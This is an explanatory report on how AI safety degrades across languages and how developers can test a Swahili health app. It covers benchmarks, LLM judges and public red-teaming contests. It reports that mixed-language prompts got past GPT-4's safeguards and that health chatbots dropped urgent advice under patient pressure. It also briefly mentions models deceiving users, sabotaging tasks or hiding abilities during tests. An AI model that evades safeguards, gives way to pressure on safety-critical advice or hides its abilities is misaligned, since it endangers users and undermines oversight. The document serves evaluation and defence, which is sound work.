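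Some tests have found much smaller gaps. AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of safe and relevant answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Human annotators made the final judgment on each answer, which makes the results more trustworthy than those from an automated judge alone, but most languages had few annotators and only one test run.

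The choice of prompts may partly explain why the gap was smaller than in Atil and colleagues' test. The institutes mixed harmless prompts with harmful ones, and if a model handles the harmless ones well in every language, its overall scores will differ less between languages. They also tested whether the models would help violate intellectual property rights, and the models did well on this in most languages.

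Even so, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili on some types of harm. Vij and colleagues don't disclose which model was which, so someone choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for a Swahili product can't use these results to pick the safer one.

Models can also score equally in two languages but fail on different prompts. In Cantonese, the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but not necessarily to the same prompts. They were as likely to fail a prompt only in English as only in Cantonese. A developer who fixed every failure found in English would probably still miss some in Cantonese. The Cantonese test also omitted jailbreaks and violent and non-violent crimes, so it doesn't show that the models were equally safe in general.

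The Swiss model family Apertus has similar safety scores across languages. Its team tested the first version on LinguaSafe, a benchmark that weights harmful answers by severity and on which lower scores are better. For crime-related harm, the 70-billion-parameter model scored between 38 and 44 in all 12 languages tested, including 39 in English, 40 in Malay and 41 in Bengali. Its fairness scores ranged from 50 in Bengali, the best result, to 58 in English, the worst.

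Apertus's similar scores of around 40 across languages may mean that the model is about equally weak in all of them. *Apertus* reports that other open-weight models score between 21 and 45 on LinguaSafe. The calculation differs somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but Apertus seems to be towards the weak end of that range for crime and beyond it for fairness. Llama 2 also had nearly equal rates across languages before its safety training, because it had no protection that could weaken from one language to another. The Apertus team deliberately left resistance to jailbreaks to guardrails in the finished product.

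An adopter should check how high the scores are before comparing them across languages. GPT-4o's rates in Atil and colleagues' test were low and similar across languages, which is what an adopter wants. Microsoft found that Phi-3.5-MoE behaved similarly in four languages, but this is harder to interpret without rates.

An average over many languages is even less informative. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) took an earlier study's results for ten languages and reported each model's worst score alongside its average. Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored only 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a better average than Google's PaLM 2 but a lower worst score. A Bengali adopter who saw only the averages would have picked ChatGPT, although PaLM 2 was safer in Bengali.

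Cohere's approach for its Command A model was more useful. *Command A* (2025) reports safety in nine priority languages, measured on the same prompts. Human annotators corrected the machine translations and made them sound natural. Cohere also measured how often the model refused harmless requests, which matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. An adopter working in one of those nine languages can compare the model's safety in that language directly with its safety in English, though only for misinformation and for violence and hate.

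### Where "1% against 35%" comes from

People often illustrate the gap with one comparison, in which harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses it, for example. The paper credits the comparison to Shen and colleagues, who got the figures from GPT-4, a closed model, in a study published in January 2024.

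The 1% in the popular version is the original study's rate for high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues list nine of these, with rates from 0% to 2%, and English is not among them. The 35% comes from their introduction, but their detailed results for nine low-resource languages average 30%, ranging from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. These rates count only relevant answers, which leaves out deflections. In Hausa, 32% of GPT-4's relevant answers were harmful, but only about 24% of the prompts drew a harmful answer. The study used machine translation throughout, and GPT-4 itself judged the answers, with no large-scale human check.

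Lucas and colleagues open their paper by saying that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to produce in English. They cite the same January 2024 study, but it tested GPT-4 and can't be evidence about GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. The claim may be true, but someone would have to test it. GPT-4o's low rates in Atil and colleagues' comparison suggest that the GPT-4 figure no longer describes OpenAI's closed models well, although some of the languages and prompts differed.

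An accurate version of the figure is that, in early 2024, about 30% of GPT-4's relevant answers to harmful prompts were harmful in nine low-resource languages, compared with about 1% in nine high-resource ones. The figure is still a reasonable warning about small open-weight models, several of which had similar or higher rates in late 2025.

### How much research looks beyond English

Adopters often won't find a published safety test in their language. Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that were not about safety. Among the rest, the number covering only English rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number covering another language rose from 1 to 35. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, although the share covering another language also rose, from one in seven to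 nearly a quarter.

Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Researchers mostly studied languages such as Swahili and Telugu as part of large multilingual comparisons, which leave little room to examine harms specific to one place. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied, an omission also common in model cards. The survey covered only papers from one family of conferences with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, so it missed some relevant work.

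In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers whose datasets covered 111 languages, many of which appeared only once. Tagalog appeared only once, although Meta lists it among the 12 supported languages of Llama 4. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while about 8% included one from the group with almost no digital text. For African languages, Lemofouet and colleagues found only a few safety benchmarks, one of which covers Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala.

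Developers of the leading models have done little to fill this gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but the developers of only five reported both safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

### What predicts a large gap

A model's general ability in a language is the most useful clue to how safe it will be in that language. Atil and colleagues compared each model's general accuracy in each language with its rate of harmful answers and found a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would mean that the more accurate model was always the safer one. Some of this correlation probably reflects differences between models rather than languages, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are both very capable and very safe. Still, if a model card shows a general-knowledge score far below the English one, an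 adopter has reason to test that language first. If the score is close to guessing, the adopter should expect many deflections, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of safety.

The other warning sign is that a product writes content on request, because the models did much worse at tweets than at conversation. Larger models may be safer, since Llama 3.1 70B was safer overall than the 8B version, but the two Qwen models didn't differ significantly.

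Beyond this, predictions about untested languages soon become unreliable. Atil and colleagues class both Bengali and Swahili as low-resource, yet Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the AdvBench requests in Bengali and 45% in Swahili. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the English rate, which was zero, or from the amount of text available in each language.

Translated benchmarks can miss local harms, such as the dangerous product advice that Inuwa-Dutse found when testing gpt-oss-20b in Hausa. They also usually test one language at a time, while many people mix two in the same sentence. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time. They point out that such mixing is ordinary speech in much of Africa, so a test in Swahili alone could miss failures that the charity's patients would run into.

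The four open-weight models gave harmful answers to between 17% and 45% of the HarmBench requests in Swahili, which the charity can use as a rough planning range. Phi-4-mini is smaller than all four and was not tested, so its rate could lie outside that range. These figures also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while most of the charity's patients will ask innocent questions. To find out how often the app gives patients the wrong dose, the charity needs someone who knows both medicine and Swahili to ask it realistic questions and check the answers.

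## Planning and scoring a test for an uncovered language or use

A downstream developer that finds an empty row in the grid has to run its own tests. It should first specify how the model will be used, because the use determines which harms matter, and the harms determine what to ask the model and who can judge the answers. The Tanzanian charity's Swahili health app is a convenient example, since other teams have published tests of similar products in India, Kenya and South Africa.

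### The use and its users

The charity should begin by writing down what its app is for and what it must not do. In this example, the app explains health leaflets, answers routine questions and tells people when to go to a clinic, but never diagnoses an illness or prescribes a medicine. Testers can then mark an answer that gives the right dose of a prescription drug as a failure, though it might be a success in an app for pharmacists.

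The description should cover the users too. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots, which offer hearing support in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and screening for a breathing programme in India. Local experts checked the simulated users against real conversations until they judged them realistic. One simulated user was a Kenyan worker who could eat only what the canteen served, which made ordinary diet advice useless. Some of the Indian patients knew their tablets only by colour and shape. The lead authors work for a testing company, so they have an interest in showing that developers need such tests, but these details about users are hard to get any other way.

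Doctors may not ask the same questions as patients. *MedRiskEval* (2025) points out that two earlier medical red-teaming exercises took the expert's perspective, one of them using 376 cases from clinical notes. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, had better material for their maternal-health assistant, which works in English, Hindi and Assamese. An existing service in India had collected 781 real questions, many short, vague and in a mix of languages. The charity has no users yet, but nurses at nearby clinics could write down what patients ask, leaving out names.

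In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT, donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five were rated high-risk, and they think tests built on invented cases would probably miss these harms. A high-risk rating doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, and Phi-4-mini may fail differently. Still, the faults they found make a useful checklist: unsafe doses, harmful self-diagnosis, missing warnings, encouragement to rely on the chatbot, and failure to send people to a professional.

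### Choosing the harms

To choose the harms, the charity needs both medical and local knowledge. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous, while a Swahili speaker knows what patients call the medicine and the rumours about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends combining subject expertise with local knowledge because fluency alone is not enough in high-risk fields. The guidance covers weapons and cyberattacks, but the same is true of medicine. In the Indian chatbot, for instance, patients used a phrase that literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell, and a doctor working from a translation would probably see only the literal meaning.

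Some harms exist only in certain places. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) draws on local institutions, online platforms and laws to define 25 country-specific types of harm for each country it covers. Local law can also make a prompt useless as a test. In the multi-country test that Vij and colleagues report, one prompt asked for copyrighted text by T. S. Eliot, but the Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

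The charity can then rank the harms by severity and spend most of its prompts on those that could kill someone. A newspaper building a Swahili writing assistant on the same model would instead test for hate speech, invented quotations and election rumours, and could largely ignore doses.

### Translating prompts or writing new ones

Translating an English benchmark is cheap and lets testers compare the same request across languages, but the translations are often worse than they look. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers rated 945 prompts from MultiJail, a safety dataset with supposedly native translations, and found notable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". The safety gap from English was much larger for badly translated prompts than for well-translated ones, although translation quality explained little of the overall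 gap.

Mistranslation can also make a request sound more innocent. In an example from Vij and colleagues, the Malay version of a prompt about forging handwriting used a neutral word for copying. Even a perfect translation may sound less threatening or more formal than the original.

Prompts that local people write from scratch can include harms with no English equivalent, but the results can't be compared with English ones unless someone translates the prompts into English. A middle course is to adapt English prompts by changing the names, places and institutions. LinguaSafe, the benchmark used for Apertus, combines translated, adapted and locally written prompts, according to Lemofouet and colleagues.

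The charity would benefit from combining them too. It could write its medical questions directly in Swahili and use translated prompts from a public benchmark for general harms such as violence and fraud. It should keep its own questions private, since developers may train later models on published ones, which would inflate those models' scores.

### Dialect, mixed language and longer conversations

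Test prompts tend to be tidier than real messages. The multi-country test used formal Farsi, though people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. The charity could write each important question several ways: in standard Swahili, in the local variety, in Swahili mixed with English, and with the abbreviations and spelling mistakes of a hurried text message. If only one version fails, that suggests the model has trouble with that form of the language rather than with the medical question.

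When the Indian chatbot ran on MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, it handled every English conversation correctly. But in Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English, it consistently missed short qualifying phrases, such as "only for a week", that determined whether a patient could safely join the programme. A test of refusals would not have found these errors, because the patients weren't asking for anything harmful.

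Longer conversations matter even more for health advice. Mittal and colleagues had an AI model play the patient for up to ten turns, often playing down a symptom after the chatbot had called it urgent. The chatbots usually recognised the emergency at first and then backed down, although the patient had given no new medical information. One told a patient who was 32 weeks pregnant and whose baby was moving less that feeling a couple of small movements "can be normal".

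In Kenya, the urgent advice initially survived this pressure in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After several rounds of changes, it survived in all of them. This is encouraging, but the same AI model played the patients and judged the answers, and the team added scenarios between rounds. In South Africa, the improved chatbot refused to agree that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. Testers therefore need to check that the advice is correct as well as consistent. They can't rely on user ratings for this, because a frightened patient may give false reassurance a high rating.

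### Testing the whole product

Patients use the charity's app, which combines Phi-4-mini with standing instructions, leaflets, menus and perhaps a guard model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, so developers can tell where a failure comes from. If the model fails when tested alone but the product doesn't, the safeguards are working. If only the product fails, a better model probably won't help.

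The Kenyan chatbot had several faults of this second kind. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, but the software closed the session when the woman sent a polite reply. In another, a user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, and the message went to the main menu instead of to the chatbot or a person. The developers tried changing the model's instructions, but they had to fix the software around the model. Testers need the app's logs as well as the conversation text to find such faults.

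Jha and colleagues also tested their complete system, which screens each question before the model answers and checks the answer afterwards. Of the 263 times the system told a test patient to seek care, 160 came from the later check, so testing the first screen alone would have made the product look much more dangerous than it was. The prewritten emergency messages were at first available only in English, which someone reading only the model's own Hindi answers would have missed.

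### Including harmless questions

*AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, argues for measuring harmful answers and needless refusals together, as Cohere did for Command A. For a health app, the equivalent of a needless refusal is often sending a user to hospital unnecessarily.

Jha and colleagues measured both errors in 450 test cases, 150 each in English, Hindi and Assamese. Their system referred 239 of the 270 patients who needed care (88.5%), but also 24 of the 180 who didn't (13.3%). It caught 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of cases that needed same-day attention. It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese, but these counts are too small to establish a real difference between the languages.

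A more cautious system would miss fewer emergencies and raise more false alarms. A false alarm can send a patient who lives three hours from a clinic on a needless trip, and after two of these she may ignore the next alarm. Before they see the results, the charity's clinicians should decide how many of each error they can accept, so that they aren't tempted to choose a limit the app happens to meet.

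### Why answers need three labels

Deflections can make a model look safe, as they did with Llama 2, so testers should count them separately from refusals. If 100 dangerous requests produce 12 harmful answers, 48 refusals and 40 deflections, the harmful-response rate is 12% for all requests but 20% for the 60 requests the model understood.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, use these three labels to test models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Their benchmark has 986 prompts per language:

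- 100 harmful requests translated from an English benchmark, and 100 harmless ones that resemble them
- the same 100 harmful requests adapted to African settings
- 343 harmful requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English, which translators then adapted for each language
- the same 343 requests in a mixture of English and the African language

Machine translation produced the first drafts, and native speakers corrected them. The mixed-language set omits Xhosa because the team ran out of time to check it.

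On average, 16 models gave harmful answers to 15.8% of the requests in English and 17.2% in six of the African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Excluding deflections widens the gap in harmful-response rates, to about 17% in English and 22% in the African languages.

The differences between languages are larger in a smaller sample, for which three native speakers per language judged five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts. The last column below leaves out deflections.

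| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Deflected (%) | Harmful among understood prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62 | 29 | 9 | 32 |
| Igbo | 27 | 22 | 51 | 45 |
| Hausa | 43 | 48 | 10 | 53 |
| Chichewa | 36 | 42 | 22 | 53 |
| Yoruba | 27 | 34 | 39 | 56 |
| Amharic | 15 | 22 | 63 | 59 |

Amharic has the lowest share of harmful answers (22%) if deflections count as safe, but the highest (59%) if they don't. The lower figure is closer to what users would get today. The higher one is only a rough guide to how models with better Amharic would behave, since they might respond differently to the prompts that current models misunderstand. A deflection also doesn't always mean that the model was confused. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it surely understands, so it may simply have changed the subject.

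Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated benchmarks underestimate the danger, because models did worse on the prompts set in Africa. In Swahili, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 9% of the translated requests, 24% of the adapted ones and 28% of those written in Nigeria. But the corresponding English rates were 3%, 23% and 24%, so most of the increase seems to come from the requests themselves rather than from a weakness in Swahili. The team had also removed the Nigerian prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which made that set harder. The results give good reason to write local prompts, but they don't show that local prompts widen the gap between languages.

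Adding English to the African-language prompts reduced deflections, as one would expect. It sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the share of harmful answers.

The harmless prompts help separate general faults from faults in handling a particular language. DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, refused 48% of them in both English and Swahili, so the refusals aren't a Swahili problem. The rate is high, though the prompts deliberately resemble harmful requests. In Amharic, the model deflected 47% of the harmless prompts, compared with 11% in English, which is clearly a problem with how it handles Amharic.

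### What the multi-country test found about automated judges

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers often use another AI model to label them. The multi-country test aimed, among other things, to find out whether this works outside English, and its results give testers good reason to be careful.

The safety institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. A third model judged every answer, and then human reviewers did. The reviewers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

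The judge's labels differed from human labels 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. It also missed refusals, including a Swahili one that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

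Vij and colleagues publish enough detail for Japanese to show how much this matters. The table covers 400 prompts per model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The judge alone would have given failure rates of 10% and 3%, while human annotators found 20% and 7.5%. Agreement was high only because most answers were acceptable, and the judge got those right. The Japanese team considers it promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. That seems generous, since a screening tool should miss very little and this one missed about half of one model's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of the other's. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators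 could see the judge's verdicts while they worked.

The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and some Swahili prompts got answers entirely in English. A "Telugu" score may therefore mostly describe English answers, which many Telugu speakers can't read. Testers should record the language of each answer separately from its safety.

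*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the next joint test, on AI agents, in which the group used two judges and asked annotators for more detail.

### Checking and correcting a judge

The charity will need fluent Swahili speakers to label at least some of the answers, with clinicians among them for the medical ones. At least two people should label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and the charity should publish how often they disagreed. Disagreement is normal; the maternal-health experts who assessed Jha and colleagues' assistant agreed only weakly about how well it communicated.

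An LLM judge that works in one language may not work in another. In *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1 matched the human annotators' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges did slightly better on average but worse in Swahili. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier work, including one study in which agreement with people was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Some of the other studies didn't check the judge against people.

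Better instructions can make a judge's scoring more reliable. Jha and colleagues' judge initially agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked the assistant down for saying "I don't know", rewarded fluent claims that had no support, and counted advice from Indian medical guidelines as mistakes. It improved substantially once the team gave it the relevant guidelines and instructed it to check each answer against them. The charity could give its judge its leaflets to use in the same way.

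Once people have labelled a random sample, the charity can calculate two numbers for the judge. The catch rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use such numbers to correct the result:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

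Suppose a judge flags 10% of answers as harmful. If its catch rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 2%, the corrected share of harmful answers is (10 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or about 14%. The sample used to estimate the catch rate has to include a few dozen harmful answers, or the estimate will be little better than a guess.

The charity should also repeat the check for each model it compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one correction between models without justification, and the Japanese results show why. The judge caught 51% of the first model's bad answers. Correcting the second model's score with that rate would give a failure rate of 5.4%, but people found 7.5%. The second model gave only 30 bad answers, so the difference in catch rates could be chance, but the charity wouldn't know that without checking.

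### How many prompts are enough

The numbers in this part are illustrative. If the charity tries 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 acceptable answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. By the usual shortcut, after *n* prompts without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Dividing the 300 prompts among six types of harm leaves 50 for each, and no failures in 50 is compatible with a rate of 6%.

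Comparing two languages takes more prompts. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 5% in English and 10% in Swahili. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive if there is none, the number needed in each language is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. If the model deflects 40% of the Swahili prompts, the charity needs 725 to end up with 435 that the model understood.

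These formulas assume the prompts are independent. Ten spellings of one question about malaria tablets are useful for finding faults, but statistically they are much closer to one prompt than to ten. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to run the test more than once.

The language work need not be very expensive. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 to correct and adapt each translated prompt and $0.20 for each label on an answer. At those rates, 435 prompts with three labels per answer would cost about $480. Clinicians will charge more, so the charity might ask them to review only the medical questions.

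### Common errors and their signs

Many mistakes leave traces in the results, so the charity should look for these before it trusts a score.

| Error | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Counting deflections as safe | The language the model knows worst looks safest, and many "safe" answers are off topic |
| Mistranslated prompts | A few prompts produce extreme differences between languages, and the answers fit a different question |
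| Relying on an unchecked judge | People find many more harmful answers than the judge, especially after opening warnings |
| Showing annotators the judge's verdict | People agree with the judge more often than they do when they label without seeing it |
| Testing single messages only | First answers are good, but real conversations go wrong several turns later |
| Leaving out harmless questions | The safety score is nearly perfect, but users complain that the app won't help them |
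| Testing only the model | The model's answers are good, but users get closed sessions, menus or messages in the wrong language |
| Letting test conversations share memory | Answers mention people or symptoms from an earlier test |
| Selecting prompts that one model failed | That model looks worse than its rivals, and every model looks worse than on an unselected set |
| Using too few prompts | The ranking of languages or models changes when someone repeats the test |

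Mittal and colleagues discovered the shared-memory error when the Kenyan chatbot addressed a simulated user, a farmer, as if he were the previous one, a new mother. By then the error had affected three of their four rounds of testing.

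## Community red-teaming exercises and what they found

The Tanzanian charity could test its own app with a few nurses and other Swahili speakers, but testing a model in many languages takes more people than most downstream developers can recruit. Governments, companies and volunteers have therefore organised public exercises in which hundreds or thousands of people test the same models. These four took very different approaches:

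| Exercise | Organisers | Testers | Models | Languages | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON hacking convention, August 2024 | Volunteers, with the model's developer | 495 | OLMo, with a guard model | English only from the second day | $7,400 paid |
| Singapore challenge, November and December 2024 | A government agency and a non-profit | 54 in person, 308 online | Four, three of them open-weight | English and 8 Asian languages, 9 online | None mentioned |
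| OpenAI's contest, August 2025 | OpenAI | Over 5,900 | gpt-oss-20b | No particular language | $500,000 |
| African challenge, March and April 2026 | A contest platform and a trade body | 320 | Six, for African languages | 18 African languages | $5,000 |

### Singapore: local stereotypes in everyday use

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran its challenge with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises outside testing of AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the in-person testers came from nine countries, and most were specialists in language or culture rather than AI.

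The testers helped decide what to look for. In online workshops, they listed stereotypes from their own countries and voted on which kinds were most worrying. The organisers had started from the categories of an American bias benchmark, which does not cover caste, so the Indian participants added it. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

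The testers then asked the models everyday questions in English and in their own language, using no more than three messages each time. Codenames hid the models' identities. Testers flagged answers they thought were biased, and an annotator accepted or rejected each flag. In one example, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one.

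At the in-person event, annotators accepted 49.2% of the 829 flagged answers in English and 67.2% of the 1,380 in other languages. Online, they accepted 1,887 of 3,104, or 61%, across all languages. IMDA thinks the in-person difference suggests that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well in languages other than English, though it calls the results only indicative.

These percentages show how often an annotator agreed with a tester, not how often the models gave harmful responses. IMDA doesn't report how many answers the testers left unflagged. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language.

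People disagreed a lot about what counted as harmful bias. For example, when a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this for leaving out other regions, but IMDA points out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. If the English judges were stricter about such cases, that would explain part of the gap.

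The scoring also affected the results. Testers earned three points for succeeding with one message and only one point for succeeding with three, so they had good reason to keep their attempts short. IMDA reports that 86% of the accepted answers took only one message, but this figure may overstate how easy the bias is to trigger.

Some of the models were also a poor match for the languages they were tested in. IMDA's list of officially supported languages shows Malay for only one of the four models, SEA-LION, but each team testing in Malay had three models. The list also describes different versions of Llama and Aya than the teams tested. Some of the Malay failures may therefore come from models that nobody had offered for use in Malay, though they are still worth knowing about because people will use those models in Malay anyway.

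IMDA does not report that any developer changed a model as a result. It planned to build automated benchmarks from the data because human testing and annotation had taken so much work. It also asked developers to state how well their models handle each language.

### The African challenge: 4,216 reusable tests

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge produced a set of tests that downstream developers can use. Zindi, a platform for data-science contests, ran it with support from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes earlier work by Google researchers and their partners with Sub-Saharan African communities in 2024, but that exercise tested image generators.

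Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required participants to submit a prompt that exposed a safety fault, an English version of the prompt, the model's answer and the type of harm. The target model was N-ATLaS for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and the much smaller InkubaLM for Zulu and Afrikaans.

Participants submitted 42,329 attacks. In the Zindi post *Final Scores Are Live*, meganomaly (2026) explains that the organisers removed duplicates, had AI judges score the rest and then reran the attacks to see whether they worked reliably. About one in ten ended up in the final benchmark of 4,216 tests, which came out in July 2026.

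Any contest that rewards people for finding failures gives them a reason to pad their results or invent failures. The organisers had to tighten the scoring four days into the contest. In *Scoring Update*, meganomaly (2026) announced stricter checks on whether an answer could have come from the target model, and stopped repeated attacks from raising a participant's score.

The tests are spread very unevenly across languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 33% are in Swahili, 22% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 9% in Igbo. Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan have between 3% and 6% each. That leaves about 5%, or 210 tests, for the other ten languages, including Somali, Wolof and Tigrinya. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) counts only eight languages, probably because GSMA names only the top eight.

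The benchmark gives the charity about 1,400 tests in Swahili. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7% of the whole benchmark, so if the proportion is similar in Swahili, around 110 of those tests concern medicine. These tests are a useful start, but Zindi lists a small model called Pawa-Gemma as the target for Swahili. Prompts that reliably make Pawa-Gemma fail may not work on Phi-4-mini, which may have faults that these prompts miss.

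The charity should also ask a Swahili speaker to read a sample first. The published account of the judging doesn't mention any check by native speakers, and AI judges can be unreliable in African languages, as Akinode and colleagues found with Amharic. Neither GSMA nor Zindi reports that the developers of the six models have fixed the faults.

### OpenAI's $500,000 contest

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also launched a contest to find faults in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Participants had three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported faults, using any method that didn't alter the weights. The contest rules on Kaggle, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), list ten prizes of $50,000 and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. More than 5,900 people took part and submitted over 600 entries, according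 to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (MCML, 2025).

OpenAI was mainly interested in subtle misbehavior, such as a model deceiving its users, sabotaging a task or hiding its abilities during a test. Holistic AI (2025), one of the ten winners, compared testing a model on its own with testing it as an agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

The rules allowed tests in Hausa or Tamil, but the scoring made them less attractive. Judges gave up to ten points for the number of people affected, with five for a fault that reaches millions and two for one that reaches thousands. A fault confined to a language with 50,000 speakers would score badly on this measure even if it could kill someone. Judges also gave up to ten points for novelty, but only two for putting known elements in a new context. Researchers already knew that models tend to be less safe in low-resource languages,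 so another example might have earned few novelty points.

The rules don't commit OpenAI to changing the model, and a corrected version wouldn't reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

### What gpt-oss-20b got wrong in Hausa

The contest did prompt at least one study of a low-resource language. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) tested the model in Hausa, which more than 100 million people speak in West Africa.

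The most serious fault involved two common poisons, an insecticide and a rat poison. When Inuwa-Dutse asked how the two benefit human health, using their everyday Hausa names, the model treated both as safe to eat. It seems not to have recognised either name. It described the insecticide as the leaves of a tree and the rat poison as an insect, and began to list what 100 grams of the insect contains.

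Inuwa-Dutse attributes this to too little safety training in Hausa, which left the model producing fluent answers at the expense of safe and true ones. For the poisons, a simpler explanation is that the model didn't recognize the words. More training in refusing harmful requests might not help with that, since the model didn't recognize that the question was about poison.

The case also shows a risk that tests of harmful requests can miss. A model that misunderstands a harmful request usually just deflects, but here the model misunderstood an ordinary health question, and the misunderstanding made its answer dangerous.

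Inuwa-Dutse then surveyed 61 people about the two products, and 98% said they were toxic, while the other 2% didn't know them. The model had got wrong something almost everyone surveyed knew. The survey doesn't show how often the model makes such mistakes or whether anyone would follow its advice. People who know that a product is poison are fairly well protected, so a similar mistake about an unfamiliar medicine could be more dangerous.

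Some other faults were less dangerous but just as basic. The model gave planting seasons for spaghetti and a local cake, as if both were crops. It also made up a history of conflict between two ethnic groups and built an argument around a demeaning proverb.

The study shows that a single Hausa speaker with a web browser could find serious faults in a model that OpenAI had already tested. It doesn't show how much worse the model is in Hausa than in English, because it reports no harmful-response rate, number of prompts or matching test in English.

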